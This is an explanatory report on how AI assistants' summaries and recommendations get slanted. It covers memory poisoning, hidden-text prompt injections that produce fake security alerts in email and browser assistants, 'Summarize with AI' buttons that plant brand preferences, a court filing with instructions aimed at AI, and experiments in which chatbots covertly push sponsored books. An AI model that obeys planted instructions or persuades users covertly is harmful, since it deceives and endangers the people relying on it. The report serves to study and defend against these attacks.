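A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to everyday conditions. Seo and colleagues had the agent summarize 120 real Reddit threads, save each summary, and answer a question on the topic. Its answers leaned toward a chosen side 45% of the time with an empty memory, 55% after it saved a summary of all the comments, and 73% when it kept only the comments on that side. With 30 threads per subject, the results are noisy, and on one subject the rate fell after the agent read the full discussion. Still, the largest increase came solely from selecting among comments that real people had written.

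A model's prior knowledge gives some protection. The model at first endorsed 0.5% of 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events. After the researchers planted support for the claims, it endorsed 28%. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, so that the model couldn't draw on what it knew, it endorsed 63%. The bookkeeper's suppliers are much more like the invented names than the famous ones, because no model has learned much about a small timber firm.

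Seo and colleagues propose checking notes when the agent saves them, using a language model to look for one-sided content that could sway a decision. In their test, GPT-4.1 caught 82.1% of the planted notes, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) of 5.6%. It did worst on politics (63%) and products (69.3%), the subjects where someone is most likely to pay for influence. The harmless items in the test were neutral comments, but a real memory also contains honest opinions, such as a colleague's view that one supplier is always late. A filter that looks for one-sidedness has no obvious way to tell these from planted notes.

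Recording where a note came from avoids that problem. After the researchers reported the attack, an automated review was posted on OpenClaw's public issue tracker. According to the review, OpenClaw's development version would mark notes derived from outside content as untrusted and keep them out of long-term memory. As of August 2026, the release that the review referred to did not include the change.

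### How much do summaries drift with nobody attacking?

Models also change the tone and emphasis of what they summarize even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

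Most of the changes were mild. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at about 4% for the worst model on reviews and under 1% for every model on the interviews. The labels can also be wrong. The paper illustrates a change from neutral to negative with a review whose author likes a tablet's apps but complains about its storage, battery and speakers and is sending it back. The summary contains much the same points. Arguably, the review was already negative and the summary was accurate.

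Alessa and colleagues measured overemphasis on openings by dividing each source into thirds and comparing each third's embedding with the summary's. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. An attacker needs no special technique to exploit this. A seller who puts the praise at the top and the defects further down will sometimes get a summary with the same emphasis, as in the hotel digest that mentioned the bedbugs last.

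Asking for balance didn't help much. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer and to cover every part of a review, the share of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that favored the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. All four models are old and most are small, so today's assistants may well do better. The study didn't test whether these changes affected readers' decisions.

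Ordinary errors like these tend to slant summaries in different directions, whereas an attacker needs the errors to favor one party. A consistent slant toward one party across many summaries is therefore better evidence of tampering than a high error rate.

### When is a one-sided source just making its case?

The lacquer company in the example wrote two accurate articles about its competitors' products. Businesses, charities and political parties do this every day, and few people would call it an attack.

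Wu and Saxena define bias as a shift away from what the search would have returned without the attacker, and they consider the shift a threat because it is covert and unauthorized. This definition lets them measure slant without saying what a neutral answer would be, even on questions with no agreed answer, but the measurement can't distinguish an attacker from anyone else who publishes. A patients' group that posts ten accurate articles about a drug's side effects changes the search results by the same mechanism, and its articles are unauthorized too, since nobody authorizes publication on the open web. If the collection was already lopsided, ten articles that restored the balance would register as a large shift.

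A better way to draw the line is by what the source conceals about itself. If the patients' group signs its ten articles, a reader can count them as one source. Wu and Saxena's attacker has a model write passages that share a stance but vary in evidence and style, which helps them get past software that removes near-duplicates. The assistant then treats one party as several independent ones. The comments in the memory study are similarly written to look like passing remarks from ordinary people. In both cases, the user would give the material less weight if she knew who had produced it, and the attacker relies on her not finding out.

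An open and honest source can still lead to a slanted answer, depending on what the user asked. A manufacturer's brochure is supposed to be favorable, so if a user asks what it says, a favorable summary is faithful. But if she asks whether to buy the product and the assistant repeats the brochure's claims in its own voice, the answer is slanted. The assistant can prevent this by attributing the claims to the manufacturer and looking for an independent opinion.

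Answers to some questions can also be checked against the evidence, which is a firmer standard than balance. One of Wu and Saxena's examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The untampered answer cites extensive clinical trials and monitoring over millions of doses, while the skewed one dwells on some experts' concerns about fatigue and long-term effects. Some experts may have these concerns, but an answer that gives those concerns the most space misstates the evidence, regardless of who wrote the sources or why. Whether carbon regulations should be stricter is partly a question about values, so counting passages cannot establish the right mix of arguments. On that question, the user can reasonably expect to hear the main arguments on each side and to know who is making them.

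## How does an assistant come to pass on someone else's persuasion?

Suppose a stranger emails the bookkeeper a warning that someone has stolen her password and that she must call a certain number at once. In the email, she can see the sender's address, and she has probably deleted messages like it before. If her assistant repeats the warning at the end of a summary, the warning seems to come from the assistant or the company that makes it. It also appears in a panel of her email program, laid out like the program's own notices. She would open the email to find out what a stranger wanted, but she asked for the summary and is reading it to see what she has to do next.

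The security company Permiso, in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026), calls this "trust transfer" and argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not summary panels. That is a plausible explanation of why the attack might work, but Permiso tested software rather than readers, so it didn't measure how often people fall for the attack.

An attacker can make the assistant raise a false alarm, recommend a product, or ask for the user's approval. Researchers have produced false alarms in three major products, and a large experiment has measured how people respond to biased recommendations, but approval requests have had very little testing.

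### False alarms in Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that an outside researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. An ordinary-looking email contained an instruction in invisible type. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email" in Gmail, Google's Gemini summarized it and added a warning that her Gmail password was compromised, with a phone number to call. Whoever answered could then try to talk her into handing over the password. The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch.

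Figueroa thinks framing the instruction as a message from an administrator helped, though he reports no comparison with a plainer version. He rates the risk as moderate because the user still has to ask for a summary and act on it. He believes the same technique could work in Docs, Slides and Drive search, but he demonstrates it only in Gmail, so his post doesn't show whether some of Google's interfaces are more vulnerable than others.

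Google had described its defences four weeks earlier in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). The company said that it had trained Gemini on examples of attacks, that it was rolling out classifiers to filter malicious instructions from emails and files, and that Gemini removed suspicious links from its summaries. A link filter doesn't catch phone numbers, so Figueroa recommends also scanning the assistant's output for them and for urgent security language.

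Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that after his post, Google pointed to its updated models and its removal of links. Google also told Fox News that it was deploying further safeguards. According to a Google help page, Gemini may warn the user, leave out the malicious content, or decline to summarize the email. In a later post, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

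Permiso compared Microsoft Copilot's email summaries across the Summarize button in Outlook, a Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Permiso began with a short email containing a blunt instruction, which Copilot refused to process through the Summarize button. With a longer, more natural email, the button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually the most cautious, although it followed the instruction in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant, adding the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary.

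In the full demonstration, that text was a security alert about a sign-in from an unrecognized device, with a link for securing the account. Permiso also got Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages and build them into the link, so a user who clicked it to protect her account could send those messages to the attacker.

Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the January 2026 report. It traced part of the cause to the way some of its programs displayed and handled links, and finished rolling out patches on 11 March. Permiso reports no retest, so it's unclear whether a false alert with only a phone number would still get through. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as important but classes it as a data leak, though the false alert could do harm without leaking anything. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that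 Defender, its email security product, would detect messages carrying prompt injections and quarantine those detected with the highest confidence. The protection is on by default, but only for customers on certain business plans.

Two months after the Copilot post, the same company showed in *ChatGPhish* (Permiso, May 2026) that an attacker could use a web page instead of an email. When a user opened a software project's page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarize it, ChatGPT gave a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The notice included a working link, with no label showing that it came from the page. In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the attacker's server. A person who scans the code with a phone doesn't have the protections of her computer, such as the preview of a link's address and the password manager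 that recognizes a false login page.

Permiso got the same result on its own page, which rules out a quirk of the software site. It tested only one route into ChatGPT and found no version that resisted. OpenAI first marked the report as not reproducible. After Permiso sent more detail, OpenAI called it not applicable and then a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline ends without a fix. Google says Gemini doesn't display images from outside sources, which should block the QR code but not the written alert.

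The attacker may not need to control the page. In *HashJack*, Simonovich put instructions after the # sign in the address of a legitimate website. Some AI browsers pass the whole address to their assistant, so a user who follows such a link sees the genuine page while the assistant also reads the attacker's instructions. His scenarios include false support phone numbers and misinformation.

Security companies ran these demonstrations and have an interest in showing that the danger is serious, and the posts on Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT give no success rates. The demonstrations do show that widely used products could display a stranger's alert as if it were their own. The bookkeeper could have caught the false invoice in Gibney's test by opening the email, because the summary contradicted it. A false alert is different because it is about her account, so the summary of the email can be accurate.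 If she opens the email and finds no alert there, she may even take that as a sign that the warning came from Google or Microsoft. She would have to check the account itself, without using the link or number in the alert.

### Recommendations with a hidden aim

A false alarm has to frighten someone into doing something she hadn't planned, but a recommendation only has to affect which product a shopper picks, because she has already decided to choose one. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured this effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, using two experiments whose plans and predictions they registered before collecting the data.

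In one experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States were asked to choose one book from a catalog of about 5,500 and told they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

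| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

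The conversation made little difference. The neutral chatbot did 4.4 percentage points better for the sponsor than the search page, a gap that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

The detection score needs some care. Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the products they thought the system was promoting. A person's score was the share of those products that really were sponsored, or zero if she had noticed nothing. The average is therefore

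detection score = P(noticed bias) × average share named correctly, among those who noticed.

With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people suspected it, and 80.1% of those were right about what it was selling, which is 17.9% of all users. When the chatbot was instructed to conceal its aim, only 14.6% noticed any bias. But concealment also made people a third less likely to choose a sponsored book.

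Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded, and found that they rarely fabricated anything outright. The chatbots praised sponsored books in glowing terms and tied them to the reader's tastes. When not told to be subtle, they also wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. They described the other books briefly and flatly or attached warnings to them. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in the conversations that disparaged the other books most. Praise had no clear association with their choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. The researchers left the tactics to the models, so this doesn't prove that the warnings caused the choices. If they did, checking the recommendation for false statements would miss most of the influence.

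After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The evidence is weak because most people in every condition preferred the dollar, so they can't have cared much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1.2 points on the search page.

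Those low stakes limit how far the 61.2% applies to larger purchases. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed a shopper's most obvious check. The comparison with labels is less certain because the plain persuasion condition ran in January 2026 and the labeled one in February. The 5.7-point gap is also imprecise, and the true effect of labels could be anything from no benefit to a drop of about 12 points.

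### The operator's aim and the outsider's

In these experiments, the researchers acted as the operator and used the assistant's standing instructions, without any injection, to tell it which books to push. The assistant could pursue that aim throughout the conversation. A seller who controls one web page has a harder job, because the assistant has to find the page, adopt the seller's aim despite any training to ignore instructions from such sources, and keep favoring the product while it reads what competitors have written.

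The finding about how readers respond carries over better, because a shopper sees only the recommendation and should respond to the same words in the same way whoever prompted them. Salvi and colleagues measured what happens after the assistant's report changes, but did not test whether an outsider could change it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a planted page gets the assistant to adopt its aim in 10% of conversations, and that the assistant then persuades as well as the chatbots did. The share of shoppers who choose the product would rise by 0.10 × 34.4, or about 3.4 points. That would be valuable to a seller, but it is much smaller than the tripling in the headline result.

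Wang and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence about outsiders, but they used only simulated shoppers. Multiplying the two studies' results would be a mistake, because an assistant influenced by a seller may argue quite differently from one told directly to persuade.

An outsider can also influence an assistant through the user's own prompt. Many people copy ready-made prompts from online libraries or use services that rewrite their questions. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) tested whether a supplier of such prompts could favor a brand without naming it. They replaced a few words in ordinary shopping questions with synonyms, then picked the versions that made a model most likely to mention the target brand. In the most extreme case, the swaps raised the chance of a mention by 78.3 percentage points.

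This worked because models are sensitive to small differences in wording that mean nothing to people. In a user study by Lin and colleagues, participants couldn't tell the altered prompts from the originals. Those who got altered prompts were also more likely to notice the target brand in the answers, and they didn't become suspicious. Noticing a brand is a much weaker outcome than choosing it, and 78.3 points is the best result for an attacker, not a typical one. But the method avoids the obstacles a planted web page faces. The slanted question comes from the user herself, so an assistant that prioritizes her words over those of outsiders has no reason to treat it as untrusted. The question also contains no instruction or false claim for a filter to find.

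### Reports written to win approval

Many assistants must get the user's permission before they send a payment, connect to an account or run a program. The user usually knows only what the assistant tells her about the action, so an attacker who can influence that description may get her to approve something the assistant couldn't do on its own.

One way is to make the account hard to judge. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant asks to update the firm's accounting software and supports the request with a page of correct technical detail about certificates and access scopes. If one line grants a stranger's program permission to read every invoice, the bookkeeper could find it only by understanding the rest. She can refuse the update, which delays her work, or trust the summary because it is so thorough.

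The other way is to ask often. If the user approves each harmful request with probability p, and any one approval is enough for the attacker, then after n requests

P(at least one approved) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A careful user who approves only 5% of harmful requests has a 64% chance of approving at least one of twenty, assuming each decision is independent. In practice she might tire and approve more, or catch one bad request and stop trusting the assistant. An attacker can make it less likely that she catches one by splitting a harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

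There is very little direct evidence that either method works on people, and Franklin and colleagues' account of both is largely prediction. The closest demonstration is a test by the security company Cato Networks (2026) of BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the user asks the agent about a legitimate-looking article that contains hidden instructions, and the resulting summary urges her to approve an authorization step. Cato Networks warns that a sales manager might connect a customer database this way and give the attacker access to it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

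That demonstration shows that planted text can turn a summary into a request for approval. It used one persuasive request with a link, so it did not test dense technical detail or repetition. The victim, a sales manager, is hypothetical, and it is unknown how many people would have approved.

The Hacker News reports a related attack on programmers that needs only one routine approval. The security company Adversa AI built a malicious software project that takes over a developer's computer if she opens it in an AI coding tool and answers yes to the standard question about whether she trusts the folder. The tool's own wording left out what the developer was agreeing to, so the attacker didn't have to write the question or alter any report.

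## Is this happening outside the laboratory?

People are trying to change what AI assistants tell their users. Companies have published links containing instructions for assistants to favor them, fraudsters have hidden instructions in invoices, and a man suing a medical group hid some in a court filing. It is much harder to find out whether any of these attempts worked.

Suppose a security firm later finds the thief's white text in the bookkeeper's mailbox. That would prove only that someone attempted an attack. The firm would need the summary she received that morning to prove that her assistant's report changed. It would need evidence that she relied on the summary rather than the email to prove that the summary misled her, and a payment she wouldn't otherwise have made to prove harm. Nearly all the public evidence shows only attempts, except for a few cases in which researchers gave a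 model text from a real attack to see what would happen.

### Buttons that ask for more than a summary

The best-documented attempts come from ordinary businesses. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant and fills in a request contained in the link. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request to these links, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in future. If the assistant saves this, the instruction may affect its advice weeks later, after the user has forgotten the button.

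Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to save a whole sales pitch, including product features, to the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

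The companies were trying to slant later answers, so the summary the visitor asked for could be accurate. As with the reworded shopping prompts, the assistant receives the company's words as if the user had written them. A careful user can see the request by hovering over the link, but the button's label mentions only a summary.

These figures count differently worded attempts, not the people they reached, so fifty prompts could have gone to fifty recipients or fifty million. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, although it published a search that its customers can run to find out who clicked. It says that success varied by assistant and changed over time, and that several behaviors reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are invented.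 Microsoft thinks the technique is "already widespread". It may be, since the buttons are mainly on websites and a search of email would miss most of them, but finding 31 companies that used it isn't enough to establish that.

### Phishing emails with two audiences

Fraudsters have begun to do something similar by email. Barracuda, which sells email security, reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). In October 2026, the company described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and her assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, which security software can't easily inspect. If the recipient ignored it, hidden text could lead her assistant to describe the email as legitimate or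 urgent.

Barracuda also gave an example very close to the bookkeeper's case. Hidden text in an invoice email told the summarizing AI to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. In both examples the attacker targeted the summary. Barracuda presented the invoice as a real-world case, but Mascellino's account doesn't mention whether any summary changed or any employee paid. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

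On 22 October 2026, another email security company, Sublime Security, observed an invoice fraud that targeted an AI assistant's actions rather than what it told the user. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly sent to financial controllers, with invented reply chains and a discount that was about to expire. Invisible characters spelled out an instruction to forward the email and its attachment to an accounts payable address at the target's own company. This could still have deceived a person, because a clerk would then receive the invoice from the controller's mailbox instead of from a stranger.

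Sublime gave the message to several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it. So text from a real campaign changed summaries, but only in a test. A summary that repeats an odd forwarding instruction might also well make the reader suspicious.

Most hidden text in email isn't meant for an assistant. Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote earlier in 2026 that the type they saw most often tries to get a malicious email past an AI spam filter. One scam contained an invisible copy of an Adidas newsletter, and another a passage from a romance novel. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases of this kind of padding in one week, but had not seen it work. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026), also at Sublime, reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based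 detection* that almost all the prompt injection they had been seeing was meant to fool security tools.

Hidden text sometimes does include instructions for the filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained a hidden instruction for the AI to classify the email as benign. But the newsletter and the novel contain no instruction, so a stricter definition of prompt injection would exclude them. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used the same kind of invisible characters as the October invoices, but only to break up words that email filters look for. Counting all hidden text as attacks on assistants would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks.

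The padding might still affect a summary by accident. If an assistant reads a scam email that is mostly newsletter text, it could describe the message as a sale announcement. None of these companies reports testing this.

### Instructions on the open web

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined web pages. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes twelve cases in which the pages' writers had widely different aims.

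| Apparent target | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 3 | Only praise for a Costa Rican spa; a top rating for a job candidate; a fake betting site presented as the one to trust |
| An action or a leak | 7 | Payments, a forced subscription, deletion of a database |
| Nothing but disruption | 2 | The word "cabbage" five million times |

Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. This is an attack on a filter, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working one. It concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique, but it rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no assistant would obey. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, but Unit 42 doesn't give the total from which it calculated its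 percentages.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and in April 2026 described most of what it found as pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI away, and helpful guidance. The guidance was from site owners who wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Google considers this harmless, but the same method could add false information to a summary. The attacks were mostly simple, and Google saw no sign that criminals had widely adopted the advanced methods described in published research.

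Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because Google doesn't say how many there were to begin with. It is also weak evidence about slanted reports, because the malicious cases Google describes involve stealing data or destroying files. Google has a separate category for attempts to have an assistant promote one business over another.

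### A motion with instructions for the reader's AI

In July 2026, the plaintiff in a Connecticut case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion containing white, three-point text that instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). The text was an attack on what the model would report to its user. According to the court's order, which Koebler quotes, the aim was output "only favorable to the plaintiff's position".

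Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the decision, recounts that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the docket on paper. The court warned the plaintiff on 31 July. The plaintiff then hid several more messages, including a link to a SpongeBob video, and on 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically.

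The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instruction couldn't have had any effect there. The plaintiff told Koebler that he was auditing the court's systems. He argued that if no AI read the text, nobody would ever discover it, and if an AI did read it, that would complete the audit. But the judge found the text without any AI. The plaintiff's argument also leaves out the other side's lawyers. Harris Beach Murtha points out that lawyers now routinely run an opponent's documents through AI, and a lawyer who got a slanted summary would have had no indication of why. It isn't known whether anyone on the defense team used an assistant on this motion.

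The judge found no American decision on the subject and turned to Brazil. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* covers a case there in which the court did use AI. The AI flagged the hidden text calling for superficial scrutiny, and the lawyers were fined $16,000.

### How common are these attempts?

Nobody has published how many reports AI assistants give users or how many of those someone has slanted, so the slanted share can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is the share of web pages that contain planted instructions. The best source for that is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which also tested real instructions and found low success rates. It searched about 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

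They searched for nearly 4,000 stock phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and then checked the matches. A search of this kind gives

number of injections = matches × share that are genuine ÷ share of all injections that the search finds.

The search returned 27,860 matches, of which 43% were genuine injections. Most of the others were probably tutorials, news stories and similar pages that only discussed such phrases. The share of all injections that the search found is unknown, because nobody has read the other billion pages. If it found half, the true number would be about 24,000, and if it found a tenth, about 121,000.

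It probably missed the more skillful injections. Of those it found, 99% try to override the assistant's task, which is unsurprising given the phrases the researchers looked for. Google's scan also began with popular phrases. A false correction like the one in Gibney's first test could escape both searches, and neither could detect a set of accurate but one-sided articles.

Counting injections also overstates how many people are involved. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, but 54 templates accounted for 95% of that total. Roughly 1,500 of the injections were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation. One website had 541 copies of a message that called it the authoritative source on its topic and advised trusting no other.

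Even a perfect count of planted pages wouldn't show how often people encounter them, because one page that ranks well for a common question could matter more than ten thousand that no assistant opens. Email is also hard to measure, because outsiders can't search private mailboxes and must rely on what security companies choose to publish.

Some material may slant summaries even though its writer had only human readers in mind. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million fraudulent emails that posed as messages from company chiefs and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. The emails included a forged thread and a fabricated invoice. A count of prompt injections would not include this campaign, but some recipients' assistants may have repeated the fraudsters' story, since a forged thread alone was enough to slant the summaries in Forcepoint's second test.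 Microsoft's account, however, concerns the deception of people.

### Who is counting, and what they sell

Most of these observations come from companies that sell protection against the attacks. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* is a sales page, and its list of recent posts shows how closely research and marketing can follow each other. Sublime published company news about stopping prompt injection in email on 21 October 2026, observed the invoice campaign the next day, and published its findings on the 26th. The timing is not a reason to doubt the campaign, because a company that has just built a detector will find things it previously missed. But a rise in reports may then reflect better detection rather than more attacks.

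The commercial interest probably affects what companies emphasize more than whether their examples are real. Their more modest statements are worth noticing because playing down a threat doesn't help sell protection against it. For example, Bertiger and Wescott called attacks on AI agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept". Google and Microsoft have mixed interests, since they sell security products and also want people to trust their assistants.

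News coverage tends to favor the more alarming interpretation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the web was slowly filling with traps for AI agents, citing findings from Google and Forcepoint. Google had found an increase, but the injections it found were mainly experiments and pranks.

### Would anyone know if it worked?

None of these accounts identifies anyone misled by a slanted report, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because the AI's role would be easy to miss. If the bookkeeper pays the thief, her firm will discover the loss when the real supplier asks for its money. An investigator will then find an email from the supplier's account with false bank details, which is enough to explain the loss without considering AI. To discover the summary's role, someone would have to keep the summary, compare it with the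 email's underlying code, and ask the bookkeeper which one she had relied on.

A commercial slant leaves even less to investigate, because someone who buys the second-best accounting software on an assistant's advice may be satisfied with it. The cases that come to light also tend to be clumsy, such as a motion with strange gaps.

The effect of this silence can be estimated roughly. If each successful attack has a probability q of becoming publicly known, independently of the others, then the chance that none of n successes becomes known is

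P(silence) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q, the chance that a successful attack becomes known, is 1% (an invented figure). Then there is about a 50% chance that none of 70 successful attacks would become known, and about a 5% chance that none of 300 would. With 100,000 successes, we would expect about 1,000 known cases. The absence of known victims is therefore fair evidence against fraud on a massive scale, but very weak evidence against a few dozen successes. If only one success in 10,000 became known, there would be about a 5% chance that even 30,000 successes would all go unnoticed.

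Steve Wilson, the OWASP project co-chair, told ReversingLabs that he had seen no evidence of indirect prompt injection as "a routine, large-scale email attack technique". He did see signs that attackers were experimenting, and that underground communities were discussing and selling tools for it. The October campaigns add real examples but don't show that such attacks are routine. Wilson's statement covers only attacks by email, however. If slanting AI reports becomes routine, it may well happen first in marketing. Unlike criminals, businesses that want a favorable recommendation can promote themselves openly on their own websites, with free tools and little risk of prosecution, and they don't need any one customer to make a large mistake.

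## How much do people rely on AI summaries?

A company that gets an assistant to favor its product gains little if users ignore the recommendation, and asking users isn't enough to find out whether they do. A bookkeeper might say she doesn't trust AI, yet read the summary of her inbox every morning, open one email in ten, and think worse of a supplier because the summary mentioned a late delivery. Researchers can survey her about trust and log which emails she opens, but they need an experiment with a comparison group to find out whether the summary changed her mind.

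Most of this research covers search engines and shopping sites, not email, and it concerns summaries that no outsider has secretly altered.

### Trust and use in surveys

Many Americans read AI summaries, but few say they trust them a lot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. In an August 2025 survey, described in Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 6% of people who had seen such summaries trusted the information a lot, about 47% had some trust, and 46% had little or none. Neither survey shows how many people regularly read summaries they distrust.

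How much people say they trust AI depends heavily on who is asked and about what. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, and half of those who had recently seen an AI search answer said they trusted such answers. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots. That figure mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots, of whom 17% trusted such news, compared with 44% of users.

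People may also misremember how often they see summaries. In a July 2025 survey by the polling company Verasight, 44% of Americans said they had seen one on every or almost every search in the past week. Browsing records from that March suggest that only 18% of Google searches produced one. Faulty memory may not explain the whole gap, because Google was expanding the feature and some people's searches may be more likely to produce summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which tested 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, found that summaries appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types whole questions into Google could therefore accurately report seeing summaries most of the time.

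### How often do people open the sources?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing throughout March 2025. The researchers repeated each search in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, then checked what the person had done after the original search.

| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
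|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the search and each person's habits. The measurements are somewhat rough because Google may have shown a different page in April than in March, the researchers could recognize clicks only on the first three cited sources, and they counted leaving the browser for five seconds as ending the session. The comparison also can't establish cause, because a question with a short answer may both trigger a summary and leave the person with no reason to click.

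A field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen (2026) deals with that last problem. Participants installed a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries for a randomly chosen group. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 1,065 people took part, all using Chrome on a desktop computer. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended with no click rose by 34.5%, both in relative terms. The fall in clicks is close to the 47% drop implied by the browsing records (from 15% to 8%). So the summaries do replace some reading of other pages, but they didn't make people any happier with their searches.

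However, searching without clicking on a result was common before AI summaries. In the browsing records, 85% of visits to pages without a summary didn't lead to a click on a search result. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website. That figure includes searches with no AI summary, so it can't show how much of the change is due to AI.

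People seem to click the links in AI search answers less often than they say they do. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen such answers said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. These results are hard to reconcile with the American browsing data, although the Institute considers the two broadly consistent. If a third of people clicked on half of the summaries they saw, and nobody else clicked at all, the overall rate would be about 16%, rather than the 1% in the browsing data. Differences between countries and clicks on further sources that the browsing data missed could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

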